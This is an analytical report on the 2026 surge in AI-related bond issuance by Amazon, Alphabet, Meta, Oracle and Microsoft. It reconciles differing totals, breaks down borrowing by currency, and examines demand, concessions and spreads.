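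The closing date matters more when a very large sale falls just before or after it. BNY counted seven deals of at least $25 billion in the first half. By the end of June, one $25 billion sale made up about 2% of the market. At the end of February, when the market had reached only $416 billion, the same sale would have made up 6%, so shares published early in a year are unstable.

The five-company share also depends on the date of the count. Brill puts the hyperscalers' dollar bonds for the year at $158 billion, $26 billion more than Vanguard counted to the end of July. That would keep their share at 11% only if total dollar issuance were about $1.44 trillion. Issuance had already reached $1.22 trillion in June and was growing by about $200 billion a month, so it very likely passed that level before the end of the summer. If Brill's figures run to late November and issuance by then was near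 $2 trillion, the hyperscalers' share had fallen to about 8%. Their total borrowing was still rising, and a good deal of it was in other currencies. Brill puts Amazon's and Alphabet's foreign-currency bonds at about $71 billion.

### Why the worldwide totals range from $236 billion to $1.1 trillion

Morgan Stanley estimated that AI-related debt issuance worldwide had reached nearly $236 billion by 31 May 2026 (The Business Times, *Global AI debt issuance to top US$500 billion in 2026*, 2026). The bank forecast nearly $570 billion for the full year (Zawya, 2026). iCapital, which runs an investment platform for financial advisers, counted $1.1 trillion of AI-related bonds by the end of July, out of $3.3 trillion sold by non-financial companies worldwide.

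The two extra months in iCapital's count explain only a small part of this. Morgan Stanley's total grew by about $47 billion a month, so it would have been around $330 billion by the end of July. The remaining gap of about $770 billion has to come from differences in what each firm counts.

iCapital's method is unusually well documented. It starts with corporate bonds of at least $50 million, leaves out financial companies, and sorts the rest by Bloomberg's industry codes. The AI category takes in technology, communications, chips, cloud and data-center companies, networking, electrical equipment, utilities and power generation. Phone companies and electric utilities are among the heaviest regular borrowers anywhere, because they are always replacing networks and power plants. For its separate counts of share sales and mergers, iCapital uses the label "Tech/Power/AI" instead of "AI" because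 power companies make up between roughly a quarter and more than half of the value, depending on the year. Its bond total could use the same label.

iCapital's AI total rose 61% from the same seven months of 2025, so it was already about $680 billion then. Morgan Stanley's total was about four times the previous year's, so it was only about $60 billion in January through May 2025. iCapital's total was that large before most of the hyperscalers' borrowing began, so its category must consist largely of companies that would have been selling bonds anyway. Morgan Stanley's category evidently contains far fewer of them. The five hyperscalers' $159 billion, from Dealogic, is about two-thirds of Morgan Stanley's total, whereas even the $229 billion that Brill's figures add up to in late November is only about a fifth of iCapital's.

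Including utilities in iCapital's total is defensible, since they build power plants and lines for data centers. iCapital uses the total to argue that AI-related companies supplied essentially all of the growth in issuance during the capital markets recovery, because issuance outside its AI category fell. A broad list is cautious in one respect, since it doesn't miss any AI-driven borrowing by power companies. But it also credits AI with any increase in a phone company's borrowing that has nothing to do with data centers.

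Zawya reports that Morgan Stanley expected issuance to pick up in the second half of the year. But to rise from $236 billion at the end of May to the bank's forecast of $570 billion at the end of December, issuance would need to average about $48 billion a month, almost exactly the pace of the first five months. Either the bank expected a slow summer before the increase, or the forecast was conservative.

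By September, full-year estimates that included chip makers, utilities and other companies with links to AI ranged from $300 billion to $570 billion, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. In late November, EconoTimes gave three estimates that differ mainly in scope: $228 billion to $296 billion for the five hyperscalers, about $368 billion for all AI-related investment-grade bonds, and $570 billion to $680 billion with high-yield bonds and other debt. The lowest figure, $228 billion, nearly matches Brill's total. EconoTimes doesn't name the firms behind most of the estimates, but the differences between them are about what their definitions would suggest.

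The Fed's $680 billion was already well above Morgan Stanley's forecast for the year, with two months to go. The Fed's measure includes Rule 144A securities but leaves out smaller private deals known as Section 4(a)(2) placements. Morgan Stanley may have used a different definition, so the gap doesn't show that its forecast was too low.

### Whether all of a company's borrowing is for AI

Every count based on a list of companies includes all of their bonds as AI debt. EconoTimes also says the proceeds of the five hyperscalers' bonds go to data centers and computing hardware. But large companies usually sell bonds for "general corporate purposes", which allows them to spend the money on almost anything. The cash goes into the same accounts as their revenue, so outsiders cannot trace a particular bond to a particular data center.

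Tracing the cash would not settle whether a bond is AI-related. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from its operations, spends $40 billion on buildings and equipment, and uses the other $60 billion to buy back its shares. It then raises its spending on buildings and equipment to $100 billion because of AI and borrows $60 billion to keep the buybacks going. On paper, the bonds pay for buybacks, but the company would not have sold them without its AI spending.

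In 2026, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure was on course to use close to 100% of their operating cash flow, compared with a ten-year average of 40%, according to a UBS estimate quoted in International Finance. The Fed said that strong cash flows had limited these companies' need to borrow until 2026. This is good evidence that AI spending caused most of their new borrowing, even if the bond documents allow other uses of the money.

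Past borrowing gives a rough estimate of how much the same companies would have borrowed without AI. Vanguard's five companies sold an average of $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 through 2024, or about $21 billion in seven months. Subtracting that from the $132 billion they sold through July 2026 leaves $111 billion. Treating all of the hyperscalers' bonds as AI debt is therefore a small error, since the subtraction lowers their share of the market only from 11% to about 9%.

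Applying the same approach to iCapital's list lowers the share from 33% to about 13%, because subtracting the $680 billion of 2025 from the $1.1 trillion of 2026 leaves about $420 billion. The 13% understates AI's effect, since some of the 2025 borrowing was also for AI, but the full 33% is clearly too high. A longer list includes more ordinary borrowing, so its total is a poorer measure of AI's effect unless there is an earlier year to compare it with.

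Counts based on lists of companies can also miss AI debt. Brill points out that hyperscalers raise significant further sums through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to own and finance particular assets. The bonds for the Louisiana data center, for example, pay for a single AI project, so their purpose is much clearer than that of an ordinary Meta bond. But a count limited to bonds issued by Meta will leave them out.

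## Who issued the $160 billion, in which currencies, and why

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold the $159 billion of bonds that Dealogic had counted by early June 2026. Microsoft, the fifth company on the list, had sold none. Amazon and Alphabet raised about a third of the total in euros, Canadian dollars and other foreign currencies, while Meta and Oracle borrowed only in US dollars.

### What the 47% increase compares

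The total covers a little over five months of 2026 but was already 47% higher than the $108 billion that the same companies sold in all of 2025. The percentage grows with every new sale. Murugaboopathy (2026) reported for Reuters that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold about $194 billion by 7 July, 79% more than in all of 2025. Two further sales by Amazon account for all of the increase from 47% to 79%.

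By early June 2026, the five companies had sold $107 billion of dollar bonds, at least eight times as much as they sold from January through August 2025. The increase was so large because most of their 2025 sales came late in the year. The Standard (2026) lists $18 billion from Oracle in September, $30 billion from Meta in October, and $17.5 billion from Alphabet and $15 billion from Amazon in November, a total of $80.5 billion. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, puts the five companies' sales in US markets at $93.3 billion for all of 2025, which leaves at most $13 billion for January through August.

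That multiple is so large partly because the companies borrowed so little in early 2025. Monthly averages are a steadier guide. Based on Dealogic's totals, the companies borrowed an average of $9 billion a month in 2025 and about $30 billion a month in 2026, more than three times as much. The increase for a larger group, hyperscalers and data-center developers together, falls between those two multiples. This group sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October 2026, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026).

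Duprey's *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026) makes another popular but less reliable comparison, that the $159 billion exceeded everything the five companies had borrowed from 2020 through 2024, which he put at roughly $150 billion. Bank of America's average of $28 billion a year gives $140 billion for those five years, but Vanguard's average of $35 billion gives $175 billion, which would make the claim wrong. Both averages are also for the US market, so the closer comparison is with the $107 billion of dollar bonds sold by June 2026, which is less than either total.

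The three totals for 2025 can be reconciled fairly well. The $93.3 billion covers only US markets, while Dealogic's $108 billion is worldwide, so the difference of about $15 billion should be bonds in other currencies. That fits a Bank of America estimate in Reuters' *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets* (2026) that the non-dollar share of hyperscalers' bond funding doubled to 30% in 2026, which implies about 15% in 2025.

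Bank of America's $121 billion is probably higher than Dealogic's figure because it includes the $27 billion of bonds for Meta's Louisiana data center. Foreign currencies can't explain the difference, since both are US figures.

### The total by company and currency

The asset manager Aviva Investors (2026) broke down the 2026 sales as of 26 June, when they had reached roughly $170 billion. The table gives amounts in billions of each currency, so the figures in a row can't be added directly. The large yen figure is worth less than $4 billion.

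| Borrower | US dollars | Euros | Canadian dollars | Swiss francs | Pounds | Yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 37.0 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Alphabet | 20.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 576.5 |
| Meta | 25.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Oracle | 25.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| All five | 107.0 | 23.5 | 22.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 576.5 |

The $170 billion is consistent with Dealogic's earlier figure of $159 billion, because *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* appeared just before Amazon sold C$14 billion (roughly US$10 billion) of Canadian bonds. In early June, then, about $52 billion of the $159 billion, or a third, was in currencies other than the US dollar. By 26 June, it was $63 billion of $170 billion, or 37%. Amazon and Alphabet together raised more than half of their money outside the dollar market.

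Including bonds in other currencies greatly raises the calculated share of the US market. The full $159 billion would be nearly 16% of the $1,016 billion of dollar bonds that ING counted through May, while the $107 billion issued in dollars is 10.5%.

The dollar column also explains some other published totals. Adding the $25 billion that Amazon raised in July gives $132 billion, which is Vanguard's count to the end of that month. Adding Nvidia and SpaceX, at $25 billion each, gives the $182 billion that Benzinga quoted for six companies. Atkins also arrives at $182.0 billion, but for the five hyperscalers alone at the end of October. The match is a coincidence, because Atkins's total excludes Nvidia and SpaceX and includes later sales by Alphabet and Microsoft. BNY's $162 billion for the hyperscalers and SpaceX in the first half of the year is $30 billion more than these sales add up to,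 so BNY must have counted something else as well, perhaps Nvidia's bonds.

Bankers told Reuters that the companies borrow abroad because they expect to need money for years and want to sell bonds to a wider range of investors. John Servidea of JPMorgan said that foreign sales let them wait longer between bond sales in the US, where heavy borrowing can push down the price of their bonds. The bankers also cited lower interest rates in some places, including the euro area.

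A company that borrows at a lower rate in another currency can lose the saving if that currency rises. If Alphabet borrows €1 billion and the euro then rises 10% against the dollar, the debt grows by 10% in dollar terms. A company can remove that risk with a currency swap, a contract that effectively turns the euro debt into dollar debt, but the swap usually takes away most of the interest saving. It can instead keep the euros, spend them in Europe and repay the debt from European revenue. Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, which led deals for both companies, said they were mostly keeping the money in the currency they raised.

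### The main sales

Oracle was first, telling investors in a filing on 1 February that it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026, about half from shares and securities that convert into shares, and the rest from a single bond sale. *The Price of the Seat*, a capefearadvisors newsletter article based on company filings, reports that Oracle added that it "does not expect to issue additional bonds during calendar year 2026" and presented the plan as a commitment to its investment-grade rating. Oracle then sold $25 billion of bonds in eight parts, the longest maturing in 2066.

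Oracle kept to its February statement for nine months. On 2 November it sold about $10 billion of new bonds and a similar amount of shares, as EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reported. The statement was an expectation, not a binding promise, so Oracle broke no agreement, but anyone who bought the first bonds because no more were coming that year had relied on it too heavily. S&P rated Oracle BBB in the summer, but the November bonds were expected to be rated BBB-, the lowest investment grade, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026).

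Alphabet also sold $20 billion of dollar bonds in February, in seven parts. Days later it sold its first bonds in pounds, including £1 billion due in February 2126. *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss) describes the £1 billion bond as the first 100-year bond from a technology company since 1997.

Buyers of Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond are paying almost entirely for the interest. The coupon is 6.125%, and at that discount rate the £1 billion repayment in 2126 is worth about £2.6 million today. If buyers began to demand a yield of 7.125%, the bond's price would fall by about 14%, twice as much as that of a ten-year bond with the same coupon. Alphabet benefits by fixing its interest cost for a century, and it can repay early if it compensates the holders.

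Alphabet's later bonds in yen, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs set borrowing records in those currencies, as its sterling sale had done. The company was also preparing to borrow $1 billion for energy projects through California's municipal bond market, which normally serves states, cities and public agencies, so that debt could easily be left out of a count of corporate bonds.

Amazon made the largest sale, raising $37 billion on 10 March and another €14.5 billion the same week. The euro portion was the biggest deal ever in the euro corporate bond market. Together the two came to about $54 billion, a third of Dealogic's total for all five companies. In June, Amazon sold bonds in Canadian dollars for the first time. Meta's $25 billion was all in US dollars.

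Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June. Aviva Investors left both companies out of its table because their capital spending covers a broad range of other activities. A bond total can rise faster than debt because some bonds replace loans. SpaceX, for example, used its $25 billion to repay a bridge loan, which is short-term borrowing that a company intends to replace, so the sale added to its bonds outstanding but not to what it owed. SpaceX will probably borrow more. It has indicated that the sale was the start of a sustained program, according to Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026).

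Microsoft stayed out of the market until 29 October, when it sold $25 billion of bonds in ten parts. *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) called it the company's first US investment-grade sale in more than nine years. Microsoft had issued new bonds in June, but only in exchange for old ones, and capefearadvisors quotes Moody's as saying the company would receive no cash from the exchange.

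Brill's figures probably stop before the 29 October sale and therefore understate the total for late November. They include no Microsoft bonds and put the hyperscalers' dollar total at $158 billion, close to the $157 billion left after subtracting Microsoft's $25 billion from the $182 billion in Atkins.

### Why companies with so much cash borrowed

In June, the five companies forecast about $800 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026, twice the roughly $400 billion of 2025, according to Aviva Investors. Some of the increase reflects higher prices for chips and other components. Goldman Sachs expected capex of about $750 billion and operating cash flow of $778 billion, Murugaboopathy reported. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes but before buying long-lived assets. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex,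 would be $28 billion on Goldman's figures, or minus $22 billion if capex were $800 billion.

As a group, the companies could almost have paid for their capex themselves, but Goldman expected them to sell about $250 billion of bonds during the year. One reason is that one company's surplus cash doesn't fund another's spending. Microsoft still expected positive free cash flow through June 2027, but by October the others had all started to burn cash, Azhar reported. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter, and Meta burned cash for the first time in more than a decade.

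The companies also need cash for uses that don't count as capex, including dividends, share buybacks, maturing debt and, for Amazon and Alphabet, investments in AI developers. Aviva Investors puts the two companies' paid and promised investments in these developers at more than $120 billion, of which about $85 billion depends on future milestones.

Cloud companies also borrow because they pay for data centers before customers pay to use them. By June, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle had signed contracts for more than $2 trillion of future revenue, nearly three times as much as a year before. Bonds let them build now and repay out of that revenue later, if the customers can pay. Microsoft didn't need the money immediately, but its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company would look for outside funding when it was attractive, to preserve its cash flow and flexibility.

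Amazon's third quarter shows how large the gap had become for one company. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, compared its operating cash flow for the quarter with its purchases of property and equipment:

$42.4 billion − $77.3 billion = −$34.9 billion

Amazon had to find nearly $35 billion from savings or investors in three months, almost as much as it had raised in its record dollar bond sale in March. Some of the spending was on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. The $42.4 billion figure is also in some doubt, because 樊 gives the same number as Amazon's free cash outflow over the twelve months to September. One of the two sources has probably mislabeled it. Either way, Amazon spent tens of billions of dollars more than its operations brought in, and its forecast for the year's capital spending had risen to $220 billion.

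### Bonds or new shares

A company can also raise money by selling new shares, but bonds are usually cheaper if it has a high credit rating. It pays $1.375 billion of interest a year on $25 billion of bonds at 5.5%. US companies can generally deduct interest from their taxable profit, so the after-tax cost is about $1.09 billion at the 21% federal tax rate. New shares require no interest payments, but their buyers get part of all future profits, so managers who expect their data centers to be very profitable have good reason to borrow instead.

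Debt becomes less attractive as it builds up, because interest and repayments are due even in a bad year and rating agencies compare a company's debt with its earnings. Oracle gave this as its reason for raising half of its money from shares. Early in 2026 it sold $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend for a set time and then turns into ordinary shares, so Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion. It also planned to sell up to $20 billion of ordinary shares gradually at market prices.

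Raising money by selling shares can be expensive for existing shareholders. In its November sale, Oracle raised $10 billion by selling 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price of $130.67 before the sale. At the closing price, it could have raised the same amount with 76.5 million shares. The discount therefore diluted existing shareholders by nearly 10 million additional shares.

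Alphabet's reasons for selling shares are less obvious, since its AA+ rating is among the highest of any company. It announced a share program of $84.75 billion, far larger than Oracle's, and by the summer about half was still available to sell. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said only that the company pays for investment with cash flow, debt and equity. Alphabet had already built up $100 billion of debt in six currencies, and a probable motive is to keep room to borrow more. Teddy Hodgson of Morgan Stanley told Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss that investors were asking how much more debt these companies would need if they were already selling shares.

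### The total for 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

By the end of October, the five companies had sold $182 billion of bonds in US markets. Between 29 October and 5 November, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion, according to Moltzen. The $182 billion already includes Microsoft's half of the $50 billion, so adding the other $25 billion brings the dollar total to about $207 billion.

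Brill estimated Amazon and Alphabet's bonds in other currencies at about $71 billion. If that estimate also dates from before the November sales, adding the €15 billion and a further C$6 billion that Alphabet sold on 19 November raises it to about $92 billion. The five companies would then have sold roughly $300 billion of bonds worldwide by late November, nearly three times their 2025 total and slightly above the EconoTimes range of $228 billion to $296 billion.

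In January, Morgan Stanley forecast $400 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2026. With a month left in the year, the companies were unlikely to reach that total. Reuters reported in the summer that Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas each expected about $250 billion, which was too low. S&P, which includes SpaceX in its list of cloud companies, counted nearly $300 billion in the first three quarters and expected more than $400 billion for the year.

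Forecasters disagree about whether the five companies' borrowing will rise or fall in 2027. In July, Goldman expected them to sell $400 billion of bonds, equal to about 35% of their capex, which implies capex of more than $1.1 trillion. By early December, Citi expected the companies' dollar bond sales to fall by more than 10% from 2026 and Barclays expected supply to fall by 12.3%, according to 中财网's *AI巨头2027年大幅减发美债 债券投资者迎来重要转机* (2026). Bank of America expected a drop of nearly 20% in a measure that includes loans and commercial paper (very short-term company debt).

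Currency can explain only part of this disagreement. A 10% fall from $207 billion would bring dollar sales to about $186 billion. To reach Goldman's $400 billion, the companies would have to sell more than $210 billion of bonds in other currencies. That is over twice as much as in 2026, when they were already setting records in most of those markets.

None of these forecasts depends on lower spending. S&P expects the six companies on its list to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, nearly three times as much as in 2025. If they sell fewer ordinary bonds, more of the money has to come from cash flow, shares or other kinds of debt. Amazon had already begun to use these alternatives. In the first week of December it sold $13 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, and it had announced plans to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys.

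## How the bonds were sold and what the volume did to their price

Amazon sold $37 billion of dollar bonds in March 2026 and another $25 billion on 7 July. The July sale drew only half as many orders, and Amazon had to offer unusually high extra yield to complete it. Analysts often cite this sale as evidence that investors were tiring of AI debt, but the order totals they quote range from 1.6 to 2.5 times the amount sold because orders change during the day of a sale.

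### A bond sale from first price to first trades

A company that wants to borrow billions hires banks to find buyers. Amazon used Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley for its July bonds. In the morning the banks announce which maturities are on offer and suggest a spread for each, called initial price talk. They usually start with a high spread to attract orders. Fund managers, insurers and other investors then say how much they want to buy, and the banks record this in the order book.

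If there are plenty of orders, the banks lower the spread, or "tighten" it. Some investors then cut or cancel their orders, because the bond now pays less. The banks stop tightening before too many investors have left, set the final spread and divide the bonds among the remaining buyers, many of whom get less than they asked for. Trading begins soon afterwards. If the spread widens in the first few days, the new owners have a paper loss.

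The spread over Treasuries on the longest of Amazon's July bonds, due in 2066, tightened by 20 basis points to about 125, according to TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026), so the banks must have started at about 145. *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) lists the final terms of all eight parts, including spreads of 40 basis points on the three-year fixed-rate bonds, 80 on the ten-year bonds and 110 on the thirty-year bonds. The seven fixed-rate parts average 80 basis points, weighted by size. On their combined $24.25 billion, Amazon pays about $194 million a year more than the US government would pay to borrow the same amount.

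Amazon would have paid part of that spread however much it borrowed. The new-issue concession, the extra yield over the same company's existing bonds, better measures what the volume cost because the old and new bonds carry the same default risk. Gerut (2026), in *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*, quotes Bank of America's estimate of 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds. According to Goldman Sachs, concessions on such deals were only 2 or 3 basis points before investors began to resist.

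Murugaboopathy gives a median concession of 12 basis points for hyperscaler sales in 2026, compared with 2.25 in 2025. The latest reading comes from an Amazon sale, so the median may reflect Amazon more than the other companies.

The July sale also lowered the value of bonds that investors already owned. Murugaboopathy cites an estimate by the investment firm Sage Advisory that the sale widened the spread by about 20 basis points on a thirty-year Amazon bond issued earlier in the year. That is close to the concession on the new long bonds, probably because investors would not pay the old price for an Amazon bond when a nearly identical new one yielded about 20 basis points more.

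### What the order figures measure

The cover ratio is investors' orders divided by the amount sold. Apollo (2026) reported in mid-July that the ratio for hyperscaler bonds had fallen from nearly 5 in February to below 2. Bank of America put the ratio for Amazon alone at 3.2 in March and 2.5 in July. The order totals in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reconcile the two July figures. Orders peaked near $62 billion, or 2.5 times the amount sold, and fell to about $41 billion, or 1.6 times, after the banks lowered the spread. Bank of America evidently used the peak. Apollo doesn't specify which orders it counts, but only the later total gives a ratio below 2.

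Some reports compare peak orders in one month with final orders in another. Murugaboopathy quotes a fall in Amazon's cover ratio from 3.4 in March to 1.6 in July. The 3.4 matches the roughly $126 billion of orders in TTNews' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*, which looks like a peak, while the 1.6 is a final figure. The peak ratio fell from 3.4 to 2.5, so demand weakened by about a quarter rather than the more than 50% that the mixed comparison implies.

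The table uses peak orders where the source gives them. The figures for Meta's two sales come from Fi-Desk's *Origination*, Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) and The Technology Express' *Meta Raises $25B Bonds as AI Debt Demand Weakens*.

| Sale | Amount | Orders | Cover ratio | Spread on the longest bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $30bn | $125bn | 4.2 | 110 bp (40 years) |
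| Amazon, March 2026 | $37bn | $126bn | 3.4 | 130 bp (50 years) |
| Meta, April 2026 | $25bn | $96bn | 3.8 | 147 bp (40 years) |
| Nvidia, June 2026 | $25bn | Over $80bn | Over 3.2 | – |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $25bn | Over $80bn | Over 3.2 | – |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25bn | $62bn | 2.5 | 125 bp (40 years) |

Amazon was the only hyperscaler to sell dollar bonds in July, so Apollo's low figure for that month reflects a single deal. Bank of America called the sale a "surprise". TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) also treats it as an exception. For thirty-year bonds alone, TwentyFour puts orders at 2.5 times the amount sold for Amazon, 3.6 for Meta, 4.5 for Oracle and 4.6 for Alphabet's most recent deal, apparently its August one. If that is the August deal, demand for a hyperscaler's long bonds was strong again a month after Amazon's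 sale, provided the price was right.

It is harder to say whether these ratios are above average, because published averages differ. TwentyFour puts the 2026 average for US investment-grade sales at 2.98, while Bloomberg data in TTNews put it at about 4, so Meta's 3.6 is above one and below the other. The two averages probably count orders at different stages of the sale.

A high cover ratio doesn't mean investors consider a borrower safe. Oracle has the lowest credit rating of the four companies but nearly the highest ratio, because it pays more. Some orders also come from traders who hope to sell within days. SpaceX's bonds weakened quickly after its June sale, and traders thought the main reason was fast-moving investors taking profits, according to 李 in *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, a Chinese-language article based on Bloomberg data.

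By contrast, when BlackRock raised $12.5 billion for a Meta data center, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley gave more of the bonds to pension funds and insurers and fewer to short-term traders. BlackRock paid a larger concession to attract those buyers. Relative to the amount sold, orders were below the market average, but the spread soon tightened.

### Why expected borrowing lowers prices now

A bond's spread can widen even if everyone is sure the company will repay. Investors care about the price they could get if they sold the bond later, and that depends partly on how many similar bonds the company will have issued by then.

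Suppose an insurer buys a thirty-year Amazon bond at a spread of 110 basis points and expects to sell it in a year. Over that year, it earns 1.1% more interest than it would on a Treasury bond. But the bond's price falls by roughly 0.13% for each basis point the spread widens. If Amazon sells more bonds and the spread widens by just 8 basis points, the insurer loses about as much on the price as it has earned in extra interest. A buyer who expects this will either wait or demand a wider spread now. Amazon's three-year bonds start at a spread of only 40 basis points, but that spread would have to widen by more than 20 basis points to cancel out the extra interest.

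This helps explain why investors resisted long bonds most. Goldman Sachs said that in the first quarter, about 15 insurers would each order $50 million or more of the thirty-year bonds in a large AI deal. By the end of the second quarter, the number had roughly halved. Investors absorbed bonds of ten years or less more easily.

Limits on how much of one company's debt a fund may hold have a similar effect. Karen Choi of the fund manager Capital Group said in an August Reuters report that many pension funds and insurers limit each borrower to about 2% or 3% of their assets (CTV News, 2026). A $10 billion fund with a 2% limit can own up to $200 million of Amazon debt. After that, it can't buy more at any spread, so the next bonds have to go to investors who have room but may be less eager.

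Investors want to know when a company will next sell bonds. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors told Reuters that unexpected sales only months after previous ones can undermine confidence and raise the cost of later deals. Amazon told its banks in July that it had met its dollar funding needs for 2026, though it left room for "opportunistic" sales. Alphabet reportedly said that its August sale would be its last in the US market that year.

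Some banks have left large sales out of their weekly forecasts of new bonds to keep investors from selling in advance, but this also makes surprises like Amazon's more likely.

### What a wider spread costs

A spread 20 basis points wider costs a borrower an extra $2 million a year on $1 billion of bonds. Over thirty years, that adds up to $60 million, or about $27 million in today's money. Amazon sold $9 billion of twenty-, thirty- and forty-year bonds in the July sale, so a concession of 20 basis points on all of them would cost it about $18 million a year.

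That is tiny for a company planning to spend about $200 billion on property and equipment in 2026. An extra 20 basis points on all $182 billion of bonds the five hyperscalers sold in US markets through October would have added $364 million a year in interest, less than 0.05% of their planned capital expenditure. TwentyFour argues that a rise of around 30 basis points in spreads has not changed how much the companies want to borrow. It compares borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7% with an average return on invested capital of 17.75% over twenty years. Most of that return came from software, advertising and online shopping, so it may be a poor guide to what data centers will earn. But the gap is so wide that another 20 basis points would hardly affect a decision to build.

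Higher spreads therefore do little to reduce the supply of bonds, so buyers have to make most of the adjustment. They also bear a larger immediate loss. If the yield on a thirty-year bond with a 6% coupon rises by 20 basis points, its price falls by about 2.7%, a paper loss of $27 million on $1 billion of bonds.

### From June's calm to September's split market

In early June, average investment-grade spreads were close to their lowest in decades. Investors had shown some resistance in April, when Meta paid 37 basis points more on its forty-year bonds than in October 2025. But in June, Nvidia and SpaceX each drew orders for more than three times what they sold. The Corner's *Record corporate debt issuance of $1.4 trillion so far this year* (2026), written by Morgan Stanley, reports $239 billion of corporate bond sales that month, 90% more than a year earlier. Record inflows into credit funds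 helped investors buy the bonds, though the bank considered this balance between supply and demand "increasingly fragile".

Prices weakened after the sales. Spreads on about two-thirds of new US investment-grade bonds normally tighten in the first few days, 李 reported. Instead, spreads widened by about 5 basis points on Nvidia's ten-year bonds in the first week and by up to 7 on Amazon's July ten-year bonds within days. Bank of America found that spreads on hyperscaler bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points on the day of Amazon's sale.

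Murugaboopathy's July analysis for Reuters compared the bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle by maturity:

| Maturity | Median spread, 2025 | Median spread, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 bp | 40 bp |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 bp | 60 bp |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 bp | 118 bp |

The group's median spread rose by about 10 basis points at each maturity, much less than the 37 that Meta had to add. This may be partly because Amazon and Alphabet, which generally pay lower spreads than Oracle and Meta, sold a larger share of the bonds in 2026. That change in the mix can keep the median from rising much even when each company's own spread rises a lot.

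The same analysis found that 78 of 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 had higher yields on 28 July than at issue, with a median increase of about 22 basis points. Long-term Treasury yields also rose during the year, so wider spreads caused only part of the owners' losses, and the higher yields are weaker evidence of investor fatigue than they first appear.

By August, the spread on technology bonds averaged 89 basis points, 9 more than the whole investment-grade market, Choi told Reuters. Technology companies used to pay less than the market average. Alphabet offered a concession of 10 to 15 basis points in its August sale, less than Amazon had offered on its longest bonds a month earlier but far above the old norm.

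Borrowers outside AI were finding it much easier to sell bonds. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters story from 22 September, describes a market that had "split in two". The insurance broker Aon drew $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds to pay for an acquisition, a cover ratio of 4.8. Its thirty-year bonds tightened by 35 basis points during the sale, compared with 20 for Amazon's forty-year bonds in July. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said that other recent sales by drug companies and insurers buying rivals had also needed little or no concession, as investors looked for bonds from companies other than the hyperscalers.

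Reuters reported that spreads were about 115 basis points for AI-related borrowers, according to Goldman Sachs, and 78 for the investment-grade market as a whole, according to ICE BofA. Some of this 37-point gap comes from the length of the bonds. TwentyFour found that 41% of the bonds hyperscalers sold had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for the ICE BofA index, and long bonds pay wider spreads whoever issues them.

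Amazon's July prices allow a rough estimate of how maturity affects spreads. Its bonds of more than ten years paid about 49 basis points more, on average, than its fixed-rate bonds of ten years or less. Raising the share of long bonds in its debt by 25 percentage points would add about 12 basis points to its average spread, even if investors viewed the company no differently. If Goldman's group of AI borrowers has a similar mix of maturities, about a third of the gap is due to maturity.

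The gap of 26 basis points between the 115 and the 89 reported in August doesn't show a rise over a month, because one figure is for AI-related borrowers and the other is for technology companies, some of which borrow little for AI.

### October to December

US investment-grade bond sales reached a record of about $1.76 trillion in late October, with two months of the year left. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, writes that LQD, a large fund of investment-grade bonds, "hardly moved", and attributes this to falling Treasury yields. A bond fund's price depends on both Treasury yields and spreads, so a stable price doesn't prove that investors absorbed the new bonds easily.

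Spreads are better evidence, and they were still narrow. On 30 November, Brill put the investment-grade average in the high 70s of basis points, about where it had been in September, and wrote that heavy supply had not affected the broader market so far. Investment-grade yields attracted buyers because they were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, even though the part that compensates for credit risk was small.

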